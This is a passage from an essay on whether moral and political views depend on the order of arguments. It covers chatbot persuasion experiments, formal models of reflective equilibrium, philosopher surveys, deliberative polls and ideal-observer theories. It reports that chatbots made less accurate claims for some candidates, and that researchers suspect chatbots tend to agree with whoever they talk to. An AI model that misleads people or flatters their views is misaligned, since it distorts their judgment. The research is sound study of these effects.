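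Almost all of these studies tested one conversation per topic, but many people talk to chatbots every day. In *Talk2AI* (2026), participants discussed the same topic with the same model over four weeks. Such data could help show whether the small lasting changes add up or whether people become harder to persuade.

### New facts or new priorities?

Suppose Ruth's city wants to close a street to cars. She believes this would prevent two deaths a year and cost local shops £5 million, or £2.5 million per death prevented. She thinks the shops should accept losses of up to £1 million per death prevented, so she opposes the plan.

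A chatbot could win her over in two ways. It could tell her that the closure would prevent six deaths, which would bring the cost to about £830,000 per death prevented, and she would support the plan with the priorities she already has. Or it could convince her that the shops should accept losses of up to £3 million per death prevented, and she would support the plan without learning anything new about the street. The two changes could look the same on a 100-point scale of agreement.

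Several results suggest that most of the persuasion in these studies was factual. Telling models to provide facts worked best, and telling them to appeal to moral values worked worse than giving them no strategy. When Hackenburg and colleagues slowed the models down, ratings of how much people had learned fell by about 12 points, nearly twice the drop in ratings of how well they felt understood. In Lin and colleagues' experiment on the 2025 Canadian election, a chatbot arguing for the Conservative leader, Pierre Poilievre, raised intended votes for him by 7.2 percentage points when it could use facts and by 2.5 when it could not.

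These results are less conclusive than they look. When instructed to appeal to moral values, the model was supposed to connect the policy to values the person already held. The weak effect shows that such appeals are a poor way to win support for a policy, but it doesn't show whether a model could change the values themselves, because no one was trying to do that. Facts can also change priorities indirectly. If a chatbot gives Ruth a dozen facts about children hit by cars and none about shops, she may start to give safety more weight, even if she already knew them all. Hackenburg and colleagues also suggest that people may treat a large number of claims as a sign of a strong case. If so, they were persuaded by the amount of evidence without taking in its content.

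In a better test, researchers would ask people about invented streets and supply all the figures. They might ask Ruth whether she would close a street if closing it prevented three deaths and cost shops £4 million. If the chatbot had changed only her beliefs about her own city, she should answer as she did before. If she now accepted closures that she used to reject, her priorities would have changed.

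The distinction matters for anyone who thinks a person should value what she would value with full information. Learning true facts brings her closer to full information, so it would be odd to count the resulting change against her. False claims take her further from it, though she could in principle correct them. A one-sided selection of true facts is harder to deal with, because Ruth could check every claim and still be misled about the plan as a whole. But none of these changes would show that Ruth's moral views could have settled somewhere else. A lasting change in how she weighs a life against a shopkeeper's income would be better evidence. The moral studies come closer to testing for such a change, but they are smaller and give weaker evidence that changes last.

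Persuading people to act may work differently from changing their opinions. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports that conversations can have sizable effects on political behavior. But Hackenburg and colleagues note in their study of expert persuaders that conversations full of information are less effective at producing action than at changing opinions. Someone can think a policy is good but not important enough to act on.

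### Persuading people in both directions

People persuaded by a chatbot may have recognized a good argument, or they may have followed whichever case they happened to hear. An experiment that tests only one side of an issue can't show which happened. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, for example, researchers told ChatGPT to argue for the consensus view of academic economists. Anyone who moved toward that view may simply have learned some economics. Sheen's chatbot likewise argued only for kidney markets.

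The large comparison with expert persuaders has the same limitation. Everyone who discussed a policy heard the case for the same side, and the debaters had picked positions they expected to argue well, so the ten policies may have had unusually good arguments. The 2025 experiments balanced left-wing and right-wing positions and showed that the models could move people in either political direction. That balance doesn't remove the limitation, because a sensible person might accept a left-wing argument about housing and a right-wing one about taxes.

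To show that views are malleable, researchers need to argue opposite sides of the same question to two similar groups and shift the views of both. Random assignment makes the groups similar. If each group then moves toward the side it heard, the difference between them comes from which chatbot they talked to rather than from what they already believed. If full information would lead these people to one particular view, at least one of the chatbots must have moved its group away from it.

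Lin and colleagues' election experiments meet this standard. Participants were 2.1 percentage points more likely to say they would vote for Harris after talking to the pro-Harris chatbot, and 1.4 points more likely to choose Trump after talking to the pro-Trump one. The shifts were larger in Canada, where people who had heard the case for Mark Carney were 8.4 points more likely to choose him than people who had heard the case for Poilievre. When both chatbots could use facts, those who had heard the case for Poilievre were 9.8 points more likely to choose him. In Poland, the corresponding differences were 9.5 and 6.3 points for the two main presidential candidates. These shifts occurred even though participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025).

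Vargiu and Nai report that chatbots made substantially less accurate claims for right-leaning candidates in all three countries. In Canada, the chatbots for those candidates were not clearly less persuasive, as they should have been if voters were good at judging the evidence.

Still, the American shifts were small, and nearly everyone kept the same candidate. The shifts were larger than the effect of political advertising, which Vargiu and Nai put at less than one percentage point. Most Americans had already heard a great deal about Harris and Trump. But Vargiu and Nai report shifts of at least 10 points in Massachusetts on whether to legalize psychedelic drugs. Less settled opinions seem to move more, as with order effects.

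The closest equivalent on moral questions is the experiment by Landes and colleagues, in which selfish and altruistic advice moved two groups apart on the same everyday dilemmas. This is better evidence about moral judgment than the election results, because the advice contained few new facts that could explain the difference. The researchers did not test how long the difference lasted.

Even if both groups change their views, this shows only that people's current views depend on which case they have heard. Ruth would also think differently of a defendant after hearing only the prosecution than after hearing only the defense, and she might be responding sensibly to what she knew each time. To rule this out, researchers could use the cleaner design for order experiments and let the second chatbot reply, so that everyone hears both cases, in one order or the other, before answering.

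## Do the differences disappear with longer reflection?

Suppose researchers ran that experiment and the two groups still disagreed after hearing both cases. If Ruth then spent years thinking about the question, she would hear the arguments again, notice things she had missed, and probably forget which came first. The difference could vanish, persist or grow, depending on how she combines each new argument with what she already thinks.

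### Two arguments, over and over

Suppose Ruth's confidence that she may divert the trolley starts at 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. An argument for diverting it moves her halfway to 1, and an argument against moves her halfway to 0. If she hears the favorable argument first, she rises to 0.75 and then falls to 0.375. If she hears the unfavorable one first, she falls to 0.25 and then rises to 0.625. An experimenter would find a gap of 25 percentage points between people who heard the same arguments in different orders.

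Now suppose she keeps a running average in which her starting view counts as much as one argument. The favorable argument still moves her to 0.75, because it is one of two things in the average. The unfavorable argument is then one of three, so it moves her only a third of the way to 0, back to 0.5. In the other order, she goes to 0.25 and then also returns to 0.5.

| Arguments heard, alternating | Halfway rule: favorable first | Halfway rule: unfavorable first | Running average: favorable first | Running average: unfavorable first |
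|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| One of each | 0.375 | 0.625 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Ten of each | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The two rules give the same result after one step, so an experiment with a single argument couldn't distinguish them. After ten of each argument, the gap has closed under the running average but grown to 33 points under the halfway rule.

Under the halfway rule, though, Ruth's confidence keeps swinging between about a third and two thirds, depending on what she heard last, rather than settling at one of two endpoints. The early arguments hardly matter. After twenty arguments, the first has about a millionth of the total weight. If two people followed different routes and then heard the same ten arguments in the same order, the gap between their confidence levels would shrink by a factor of 1,024.

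The evidence so far fits neither rule perfectly. Under the running average, someone who had already weighed twenty arguments would move only about two points on hearing another. But the philosophers who told Schwitzgebel and Cushman that they had a stable opinion were as affected by order as the rest, which looks more like the halfway rule. The effect of talking to a chatbot also mostly fades within months, so a large shift today may leave almost no difference later. However, people who defended an altered answer in the choice blindness experiments moved further toward it, which suggests that defending an early judgment can sometimes strengthen a person's support for it.

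### Three claims that can't all be true

Ruth might also reflect by deciding which claims to accept. Each of these is attractive on its own:

- Diverting the trolley in Switch is permissible.
- Pushing the man in Push is wrong.
- There is no moral difference between the two.

Any two of the three claims can be true together, but not all three. Suppose Ruth considers them one at a time and accepts each claim unless it contradicts what she has already accepted. She will accept the first two and reject whichever comes last.

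| Claim considered last, and so rejected | What Ruth ends up believing | Who thinks something similar |
|---|---|---|
| No moral difference | She may divert but may not push | A defender of the Doctrine of the Double Effect |
| Push is wrong | She may do either | A consequentialist |
| Switch is permissible | She may do neither | Thomson in 2008 |

The three claims can be considered in six orders, and two of those orders lead to each endpoint. More time doesn't remove the differences, because if Ruth goes through the claims again next year, she will still accept the same two, and the third will still contradict them.

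She could avoid this by reopening her earlier decisions. Suppose she is 90% confident that pushing is wrong, 80% confident that diverting is permissible, and 60% confident that there is no moral difference. If she always drops the claim she is least sure of, she will reject "no moral difference" in every order. But this works only if the order doesn't affect her confidence. If reading Push first lowered her confidence that diverting is permissible from 80% to 55%, she would drop that claim instead, and her conclusion would again depend on the order.

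### When does the order matter?

In *A Model of Path-Dependence in Decisions over Multiple Propositions* (2004), the political theorist Christian List studied the rule of keeping whatever one accepted first, which he calls priority to the past. A person begins with an inclination to accept or not accept each of several linked claims, judged in isolation. She then considers the claims in some order and follows her inclination on each one unless her earlier decisions already settle it. List proved that she would accept some claim in one order and deny it in another if, and only if, her initial inclinations are inconsistent with one another.

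In outline, the proof has two cases. If Ruth's inclinations are jointly inconsistent, one consistent group of them implies some claim and another consistent group implies its denial. She will accept everything in whichever group she considers first, along with what it implies, so she will accept the claim in one order and its denial in another. If all her inclinations can be true together, nothing she accepts can contradict any of them, so no two orders can lead to contradictory results.

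A milder kind of path dependence can occur even then. If Ruth has not worked out everything her views imply, she may consider an implication before the claims that support it, leave it undecided, and never return to it. She would have accepted it if she had considered those claims first.

In an example from List's 2002 working paper version, a man is inclined to accept that compulsory national service is justifiable, that it reduces youth crime, and that it is justifiable if it reduces youth crime. But he also thinks that young people should be free to plan their own lives after school, and that if they should, compulsory service is not justifiable. If he starts with freedom, he rejects national service and later denies that reducing crime would justify it. If he starts with crime, he accepts national service and later denies that young people should be free to make their own plans. He reasons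 validly at every step in both orders.

List points out that the order doesn't affect the outcome for a sufficiently rational individual, because she starts with consistent views and accepts everything they imply. But such a person has no conflicts between principles and cases to resolve, so she hardly needs reflective equilibrium. For everyone else, the result means that priority to the past makes the outcome depend on the order exactly when there is a contradiction to remove.

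One can object that nobody should follow this rule in ethics. List defends it mainly for settings such as courts, which have to respect precedent, and governments, which lose credibility if they go back on their commitments. He also mentions the opposite rule, accepting the newest claim and revising older ones to fit. Under that rule, the result of Ruth's reflection would still depend on order, since she would always keep the claim she considered last. To avoid this, she needs a way to compare the claims that doesn't depend on when she considered them.

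Groups have a harder time avoiding the effects of order. List describes a government of three people who agree that raising spending on education, health care and defense together would require higher taxes. Two of the three favor each spending increase, but all three oppose higher taxes. If they vote on taxes first, they reject the tax increase and later have to give up one of the spending increases. If they vote on taxes last, the spending they have already approved commits them to raising taxes. The majority's views are inconsistent even though each member's are consistent. List proved that no way of combining opinions can always avoid this if it gives every member equal weight, allows any consistent set of individual views, and reaches a decision on every claim.

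Philosophers build on what their colleagues already accept, so the order in which the discipline takes up cases could shape its consensus even if no philosopher held inconsistent views. Otsuka suspected something similar about Loop.

*Framing as Path Dependence* (Gold and List, 2004) applies the same model to framing effects. It treats a person's choice as a target claim that she decides after considering background claims. A change in wording can then change her decision by changing which background claims she considers first. In the original disease problem, for example, "200 people will be saved" might bring to mind the value of a sure rescue, while "400 people will die" might bring to mind the horror of a sure loss. If this is right, the remedy is to find the hidden inconsistency, which someone might do with more time.

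### A computer model of reflective equilibrium

Priority to the past is much cruder than the back-and-forth adjustment that Rawls described. Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equlibrium Precise*, built a model that a computer can run. It contains a fixed list of sentences about a topic, along with their negations and the valid arguments that connect them. The simulated thinker has a set of commitments, which are the sentences she accepts, and a theory, which is a set of principles from the same list. The computer scores each combination of commitments and theory on three measures:

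- Account (*A*) is how closely the theory's implications match her commitments.
- Systematicity (*S*) is how much the theory implies with how few principles.
- Faithfulness (*F*) is how well she has kept the commitments she started with.

The total score is a weighted sum. In their main examples, it is 0.35*A* + 0.55*S* + 0.10*F*.

The thinker first adopts the theory that scores highest with her current commitments, then the commitments that score highest with that theory, and repeats both steps until nothing changes. This process always ends, because the score never falls and there are only finitely many combinations, but it can end below the best possible score. In 500 runs from random starting commitments, it reached the best score 95% of the time. In 75% of those successful runs, the theory also implied every commitment and nothing else, which the researchers call full reflective equilibrium.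 When they varied the weights instead, the figures were 88% and 65%.

One of their examples shows how a single starting point can have two equally good endpoints. The thinker begins with five commitments and can adopt either of two simple principles, which contradict each other. Each principle implies three of the commitments, contradicts one, and has no implication for the fifth. Because of this symmetry, both endpoints get the same score, and random choices along the way determine which one the process reaches. If she had started by denying one of those five sentences, only one of the principles would have come out best.

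Exact ties between moral theories may be rare. But an exact tie requires precise scores, and Ruth has none. If she can't say how much simplicity matters compared with fidelity to her verdict on Push, she may be unable to rank two theories that a computer with fixed weights could rank. Beisbart and colleagues see it as one benefit of their model that it requires defenders of the method to say how they would make such trade-offs.

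### How often do simulated thinkers agree?

Freivogel (2023), in *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?*, ran this model on a much larger scale. He illustrates it with a small version of the trolley problem. The thinker starts by accepting that a judge must not have an innocent person executed to save five hostages, that a bystander may divert the trolley, and that a bystander must not shove a man in front of it. One principle she could adopt is that a person must let five die if saving them requires killing someone else. This principle implies her verdicts about the judge and the shove but contradicts the one about diverting the trolley. With the weights Freivogel chose, she adopts the principle and changes her mind about diverting the trolley.

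Thomson reached that conclusion in 2008, and Freivogel took the sentences from another philosopher's reconstruction of her article. But this is little support for her conclusion, because the four-sentence list includes no rival principle, such as the Doctrine of the Double Effect, that would have fitted all three verdicts.

For the main simulations, Freivogel generated 13,000 random sets of arguments about seven unnamed sentences and picked two random starting points for each. Of the 26,000 starting points, 13,621 led to at least one full equilibrium. Of these, 77% led to only one, whatever random choices the process made. In the other 23%, the same thinker with the same starting commitments could end up in more than one.

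Different starting points mattered more. In 2,444 pairs, each thinker had exactly one possible full equilibrium, and it was the same for both thinkers in only 27% of these pairs. Reflection still brought the thinkers somewhat closer. The two thinkers' commitments could all be true together in only 7% of the pairs at the start, but in 31% of the pairs of endpoints. Their average similarity, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.46 to 0.57.

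Freivogel also took 30 sets of arguments and tried every possible starting point, 2,186 for each set. In a typical set, about 870 of these led to a full equilibrium, but to only 22 different ones. He argues that critics are therefore wrong to say the method could justify anything. But in all 30 sets, every sentence was accepted in some equilibrium and denied in another. A thinker free to choose her starting point could therefore reach any single verdict she wanted, though not any combination of verdicts.

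The results depend on the weights:

| Weights for account, systematicity and faithfulness | One endpoint from the same start | Same endpoint from two different starts | Typical number of endpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35, 0.55, 0.10 | 83% | 34% | 16 |
| 0.55, 0.35, 0.10 (main simulations) | 77% | 27% | 22 |
| 0.70, 0.20, 0.10 | 78% | 31% | 32 |
| 0.55, 0.20, 0.25 | 79% | 24% | 33 |
| 0.46, 0.10, 0.44 | 78% | 15% | 55 |

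Different thinkers tend to converge when systematicity gets more weight and stay apart when faithfulness does. The weighting barely changes the share of starting points that lead to a single endpoint.

The 23% figure measures how often the standards themselves allow more than one endpoint, not the share of people for whom the order of cases matters. The simulated thinker considers the whole list at every step, so she never meets one case before another. Her routes differ only when two options tie and the computer picks one at random. Someone who considers cases one by one has further chances to diverge, and Freivogel expects a realistic topic with a hundred or more sentences to produce many more ties. He also had to leave out nearly half of the starting points because they led to no full equilibrium.

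One reason for more optimism is that these thinkers never talk to each other or notice that they disagree. A real person who learned that someone equally careful had reached a different view might start reflecting again. Freivogel leaves open whether this would produce more agreement or more polarization.

### Judging one case at a time

Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023), in *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, simulated people who meet cases in sequence, as Ruth does. Each case is a string of five yes-or-no features. A moral rule consists of a model case and a tolerance, which is the maximum number of features in which a case can differ from the model and still be covered by the rule. The simulated person sorts cases into those she accepts and those she rejects. Some cases come with an intuition. If it conflicts with her rule, she can change the model case, change the tolerance,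 ignore the intuition, or postpone the case.

The researchers ran communities of ten such people. When the members began with different rules, they usually ended in close to ten different equilibria. Even when they all began with the same rule, they drifted apart, and they drifted further the more intuitions they had. Two people can respond differently to each conflict between an intuition and a rule, so having more intuitions gives them more chances to diverge.

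The communities did well only when their members shared almost everything: the starting rule, the way of handling conflicts, the ranking of features, the proportion of cases they had intuitions about, and the order of the cases. Baumgaertner and Lassiter consider this combination implausible in real life. To test whether well-organized intuitions would lead members to agree, they also added a feature that a case had to have to be intuitively acceptable. This helped only when members had few intuitions.

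They argue that real people should do no better, because they made the simulation as favorable to reaching equilibrium as they could. One of their simplifications undercuts this argument. A simulated person never reconsiders a case once she has accepted or rejected it. This ensures that she reaches an equilibrium, but it also makes her early decisions binding, as priority to the past does. If longer reflection removes the effects of order, it presumably does so by letting people reconsider their earlier decisions. The simulation therefore shows how far people can diverge when they don't reconsider, but not how much of that divergence would remain if they did.

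Researchers can't determine from any of these models which rule people actually follow. They would have to observe people who have reflected for a long time, and the best-documented group is again professional philosophers.

### Philosophers eleven years apart

In 2009, Bourget and Chalmers asked professional philosophers for their views on 30 questions in the first PhilPapers Survey, which had 931 respondents. They invited 7,685 philosophers to take a second survey in 2020, and 1,785 (23%) completed it. Respondents to either survey counted as holding a view if they accepted or leaned toward it.

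In the 2020 survey, 63% said one ought to divert the trolley in Switch and 13% said one ought not to. In a case like Push, which was new to the survey, 22% said one ought to push the man and 56% said one ought not to. The rest were undecided or gave other answers. On ethical theory, 25% favored only virtue ethics, which starts from what a person of good character would do, 21% favored only consequentialism, and 20% favored only deontology, which holds that duties limit what we may do for the sake of good results. Most of these people have had years to think about the arguments, and no theory is close to general acceptance among them.

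Among philosophers who answered both surveys, the largest shift on any question was a swing of 5.9 points toward not diverting the trolley. For a question with two main answers, a swing is half the change in the gap between them, so the lead of "divert" over "don't divert" shrank by about 12 points. At least six people in every hundred must have changed their answers. In the same group, virtue ethics gained 4.4 points and consequentialism lost 4.0. Most swings on other questions were under 2 points.

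Over eleven more years, these philosophers moved away from the majority view on Switch and did not come closer to agreement. Random fluctuation alone shouldn't cause this, since it would leave the overall proportions about the same. Thomson's 2008 article may have persuaded some of them, but the survey had no question about why people changed their minds. Slight changes to the answer options may also have contributed.

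More people may have changed their views on other questions than the small swings suggest, because changes in opposite directions cancel out. As with order effects, the swings set only a lower limit on how many people changed.

The surveys also can't separate the effect of what philosophers read and were taught from the effect of the convictions they started with, because nobody randomly assigned their reading. A consequentialist and a deontologist may disagree because they read Singer and Thomson in different orders, because they studied with different teachers, or because they had different convictions before they read any philosophy. The word "ought" adds another difficulty, because neither answer quite fits someone who thinks diverting the trolley is permissible but not required.

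### Deliberative polls

In the 1980s, the political scientist James Fishkin developed the deliberative poll, a method meant to find out what the public would think about an issue if it had time to consider it properly. The organizers survey a random sample of citizens, give them balanced briefing materials, and have them discuss the issue in small groups and question experts who disagree. Then they survey them again. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) reports that average opinion often changes substantially and that participants also learn facts about the issue.

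Hewitt and colleagues used data from four American polls held between 2019 and 2023, each with 393 to 962 participants. The topics included taxes, climate policy, voting rules and how chatbots should behave. Overall, participants' answers moved closer together. On a scale from 0 to 10, the gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican fell by 0.31 points, and the standard deviation, which measures how spread out the answers are, fell by 0.13.

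This resembles Freivogel's result that reflection makes views more alike but not identical. Unlike his simulated thinkers, though, participants in a poll talk to each other, so some of the agreement could come from a wish to get along. The figures also compare opinions before and after the discussions, so they don't show whether the participants were still closer together months later. The results on chatbot conversations are a reason not to assume that they were.

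### Ten minutes with a chatbot

Deliberative polls are slow and expensive, but most people now have access to a chatbot. *DeliberationBench* tests whether talking to a chatbot changes opinions in the same direction as taking part in a deliberative poll. It argues that people who disagree about taxes can still agree that balanced discussion is a fair way to change someone's mind, so chatbot influence that resembles it is less worrying. The paper makes no claim about which policies are right.

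Hewitt and colleagues recruited 4,088 Americans and asked their opinions on some of 65 proposals from the four polls. Three quarters of them then discussed the topic with one of six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The others talked to a model about travel. The researchers encouraged people to treat the chatbot as a discussion partner and did not tell it to persuade anyone. Conversations on the assigned topics lasted about ten minutes on average.

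About 44% of the people who discussed the proposals said the conversation had changed their views. Their answers moved by an average of 0.94 points on the political questions and 1.30 on the questions about chatbots, again on a 0-to-10 scale. These averages count movement in either direction, so they include some random fluctuation.

Across the proposals, average opinion tended to move in the same direction as it had in the polls. This association was statistically significant for the political questions (p = 0.02) and the questions about chatbots (p = 0.01), but did not appear among people who had talked about travel. The six models had similar effects, although participants liked some much better than others.

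If two such different routes move opinion in the same direction, the most encouraging interpretation is that more information tends to lead people to the same views. But the experts who prepared the briefing materials may share assumptions with the texts the models learned from. The polls were also held before these models came out, so the models could have learned from reports of the results. Hewitt and colleagues warn that similar changes in opinion need not come from similar reasoning.

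Average opinion moved in the same direction on both routes, but only the polls reduced disagreement. With the conversations, the gap between Democrats and Republicans hardly changed, and the standard deviation rose by about 0.1, although this was not significantly more than in the control group (p = 0.07). The researchers suspect that chatbots tend to agree with whomever they are talking to, but they did not test this.

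### Sending people down different routes

The polls and the chatbot experiment involved different people in different years, and participants were not randomly assigned to one or the other. Within the chatbot experiment, which model people talked to and whether they discussed the proposals at all were randomized, but the conversations lasted only minutes.

The polls' organizers randomly assigned participants to small groups. Two groups discussing the same proposal would hear somewhat different arguments in a different order. If their average opinions ended up further apart than chance would explain, that would be evidence that the course of the discussion affected their opinions. *DeliberationBench*, however, compares only averages across whole polls. Even a comparison of groups would mix the effects of argument order with those of the speakers' personalities, and it would cover a short period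 of discussion rather than years of thought.

A year-long ethics course would allow a better test. Half the students could study Push, the Doctrine of the Double Effect and its defenders in the fall, then Switch and the arguments for saving the greater number in the spring. The other half would do the reverse. At the end, everyone would review all the material in the same order, which should remove most differences that depend only on what people heard last. The researchers would then ask the students which verdicts and principles they accept, and ask again a year or two later.

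Such a study would need about 400 students in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 10 percentage points on a question that divides people evenly. If half of the students stopped answering before the final survey, it would have to start with 1,600. Oktar and colleagues' semester-long study had 137 philosophy students.

A gap that persisted through the review and the following years would be strong evidence that order can have a lasting effect on considered judgments. Even without a gap, the fall readings could have made some students stricter and others more lenient.

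## Does idealized reflection have a single endpoint?

Even if students' judgments still differed after such a course, the students would have had limited time and imperfect memories. Several theories in ethics define what is right, or what is good for a person, by how an ideally informed judge without those limits would respond. If two such judges could reflect faultlessly and still disagree, these theories would give two answers or none, and more study wouldn't resolve the disagreement.

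### Four theories that need an endpoint

Roderick Firth proposed in 1952 that an act is right if an ideal observer would approve of it. This observer knows all the non-moral facts, can imagine them vividly, and is impartial, dispassionate, consistent and otherwise a normal human being. *Moral Response-Dependence, Ideal Observers, and the Motive of Duty* (2004) puts such theories in the same family as divine command theories, because both define morality by the reactions of a particular kind of individual. If two of Firth's observers disagreed about Push, his theory could not settle whether pushing the man is right.

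Richard Brandt, who criticized reflective equilibrium for its starting points, began with a person's desires instead. He counted a desire as rational if it would survive repeated, vivid exposure to the relevant information, and he defined what is good in terms of such desires. Theories like his require a single endpoint for each person, but what is good for Ruth may differ from what is good for her neighbor.

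In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Michael Smith made a stronger claim, that a person has reason to do something only if all fully rational people would want it done in her circumstances, whatever desires they started with. He was optimistic that they would agree, partly because moral argument often produces agreement. If they would not, his account implies that nobody has any such reasons, so multiple endpoints pose the greatest problem for his view.

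In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky asked what a very powerful AI should do. He proposed that it should begin with what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster" and were more the people we wish we were. In his simplest example, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. A helpful friend would see that Fred wants box B.

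Yudkowsky expected harder questions to have less definite answers. He used "spread" for cases where a person's extrapolated wishes could develop in several ways, and "muddle" for cases where they contradict each other. Where humanity's future depends on decisions it has not yet made, he wanted the AI to leave the options open and wait. His proposal can therefore work even if reflection has several endpoints, but the less they overlap, the less guidance the AI would have.

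### Can anyone be fully informed?

Full-information theories work only if the information determines what the person would want. David Velleman objected to Brandt in 1988 that people can represent the same facts in different ways, and that the representation affects what they want. An ideally informed person would know both descriptions of the disease problem, for example, but she would still have to picture the outcome in some way, and the facts don't determine which picture should guide her. *Brandt's Instrumentalism* quotes Brandt's admission of a related difficulty, that people can't hold every feature of their options adequately in mind at once. He advised them to come as close as they could.

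Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argued that the whole approach is unworkable because a person can judge some lives only by living them, and living one life can change how she experiences another. For example, someone who has kissed many people can no longer find out what a different first kiss would have been like.

*Against utilitarianism*, an online reconstruction of Sobel's argument, distinguishes two ways an ideal judge might gather the experience she needs. She could live the lives one after another, but the early ones would affect her reactions to the later ones, so the idealization would have its own order effect. Or she could forget each life before starting the next. She would have to recover all her memories at the end and compare the lives from a single point of view, which might be nothing like those she had while living them.

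One reply in *Against utilitarianism* is that Sobel demands a judge who never errs, a standard no moral theory could meet. This reply is more useful to someone who uses an ideal judge to find out what is good than to someone who thinks the judge's verdict makes things good, because on the second view there is no separate fact for the verdict to get wrong.

Connie Rosati worried that becoming fully informed might change a person so much that she would have no reason to accept her informed self's authority. Rosati also thought theories like Brandt's left no room for ideals that conflict with a person's current motives. Beaulieu (1997), in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, answers the second point by counting a person's ideals among her motives.

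*Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires* (Shemmer 2011) describes a case close to path dependence. A man's fully informed self converts to a religion, which his information permits but doesn't require. He now wants the man to follow him, and the man considers this unreasonable. If the fully informed self had not converted, he would presumably have given different advice from the same facts. Full information therefore leads to a single result only if the person never faces an optional change like this one.

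*A defence of informed preference satisfaction theories of welfare* argues that informed-preference theories are more plausible than their critics claim.

### Why idealize at all?

In his 2005 article "Why Idealize?", David Enoch challenged theories on which people's responses create value rather than detect it. He compared these responses to a watch's readings. If Ruth wants to know the time, she has good reason to keep her watch's battery charged, because there is a correct time for the watch to match. But if the watch's reading determined the time, a weak battery would be no defect. Similarly, if Ruth's desires make things good for her, it is unclear why we should consult the desires of an improved Ruth instead of the ones she has. Enoch suspected that philosophers idealize because people's actual desires lead to conclusions that seem wrong, and he thought this was a poor reason for anyone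 who denies that there is an independent standard of value.

Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, defended the kind of theory he had attacked in 1994. He argued that a desire formed on false information is, in a sense, not a desire for the thing as it really is. He compared idealization to carefully testing which ice cream someone likes best. The testers might have her cleanse her palate between flavors and vary the order, so that lingering toothpaste doesn't spoil whichever flavor comes first. These precautions make sense even if nobody knows in advance which flavor will win. They give her an accurate impression of each flavor, and the result then depends on her own liking. Enoch, in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*, maintained that the problem remains.

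Sobel was writing about well-being, though he thought his defense also applied to reasons for action. His defense justifies removing an order effect that comes from a poor grasp of the options. If reading Push first upsets Ruth so much that she hardly takes in the five people in Switch, her verdict isn't really about Switch. But she could understand both cases perfectly and still be unsure whether it matters that one death is a means and the other a side effect. More facts about the trolley wouldn't settle that for her, so the order of the cases may still affect her verdict even when she understands them accurately.

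### Which idealization?

In a 2021 essay, Carlsmith asks how anyone could choose the right way to idealize a person. If people had one fixed goal, extra information would only help them achieve it. But people have conflicting desires and intuitions, which idealization has to turn into a coherent set of values. Nobody can test a procedure by checking whether it preserves the person's true values, because on this kind of theory those values are whatever the procedure produces.

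He imagines meeting a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. This other self's ideal world consists of tiny mirrored machines that bounce light around in complicated patterns, and it can't explain to him why this is good. He can create either that world or a world of happy puppies, and the other self insists that choosing the puppies would be a terrible mistake. It may have seen something precious that he can't see, or its values may have gone wrong, and he has no obvious way to tell which.

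A more ordinary example is a novel that contains no falsehoods or logical errors but reliably turns altruists into egoists. Everyone who has read it thinks it helped them see the truth. An altruist who knows about this effect may consider the book brainwashing, which raises the question of whether her idealized self should read it.

The facts don't determine how much weight a person should give simplicity against intuition, or whether she should decide in a calm mood or an emotional one, so giving her all the facts is not enough to choose a procedure without consulting her attitudes. Carlsmith also suggests that two versions of a person might learn the same facts, read the same books and have the same experiences, but in a different order, and end up with very different values. He compares this to meeting someone who loves the Stoics and is about to start a medical residency in Delaware.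 You move there with her, read Seneca, and form friendships and opinions you would otherwise never have had.

A person's own view of how to reflect may not settle which procedure to use, because she may be torn about it, and her answer might depend on the weather or on what she has been reading. Some people would also choose to lock in their present beliefs before learning much, which seems like a mistake about how to reflect. To ask what procedure she would choose once idealized, we first need to know how to idealize her. Requiring that people endorse the procedure after following it doesn't help much, because someone who became an egoist by reading a novel will be glad to have read it.

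Idealized reflection also has no obvious stopping point. If the standard is what ten copies of Ruth would conclude after a thousand years of thought, a hundred copies thinking for a billion years might find mistakes the ten had missed.

Carlsmith's argument doesn't depend on experiments. He raises path dependence as a possibility, and his examples make it plausible, but they don't show that it would persist under ideal conditions. His point about the choice of procedure is more secure. Even if each way of idealizing Ruth had one endpoint, different ways could have different endpoints, and the theories would need a reason to prefer one way over the others.

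### From order effects to several endpoints

The experiments on order and persuasion might turn Carlsmith's possibility into something more. One could argue as follows:

1. People's moral judgments depend on the order in which they meet cases and on which arguments they hear.
2. The same is true of their considered judgments.
3. It would still be true after idealized reflection.
4. So idealized reflection has more than one endpoint.

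Many experiments support the claim about moral judgments in general, at least for cases like Switch. There is less evidence about considered judgments. Order affected even philosophers who reported stable opinions, but it did not reliably affect the principles they endorsed. Chatbots had small lasting effects on political questions, where facts may explain the change.

Nobody has tested the claim about idealized reflection, and nobody can test it directly, because no one has full information or unlimited time. The formal models show only that the claim could be true, depending on how a person reflects. An ideal reasoner would surely reconsider her earlier decisions, which would remove one source of path dependence, but she might still face ties between theories.

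Even if order continued to matter, reflection might have no endpoint rather than several. Under the halfway rule, for example, Ruth's confidence would never settle.

Full information would also include order effects. An idealized Ruth would know that she could have reached a different view by another route, and she could study the reasoning that would have led her there. She might then reconsider until both routes led to the same view, or she might think, like the reader of the egoist novel, that she had been lucky to take the right one. Experimenters could look for the beginnings of either reaction by finding people whose views still differed long after they had met the arguments in different orders, telling them what had caused the difference, and having each group explain its reasoning to the other.

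The experiments therefore make multiple endpoints somewhat more plausible, but they leave a large gap between ordinary people's considered judgments and ideal ones. Defenders of idealized reflection also have replies that don't depend on closing that gap.

### Running every order

An ideal reasoner has unlimited time, so she could consider the arguments in every possible order, even though twenty arguments have about 2.4 quintillion orders. No single order would then determine the result. Sobel's ice cream test varies the order of the flavors for a similar reason.

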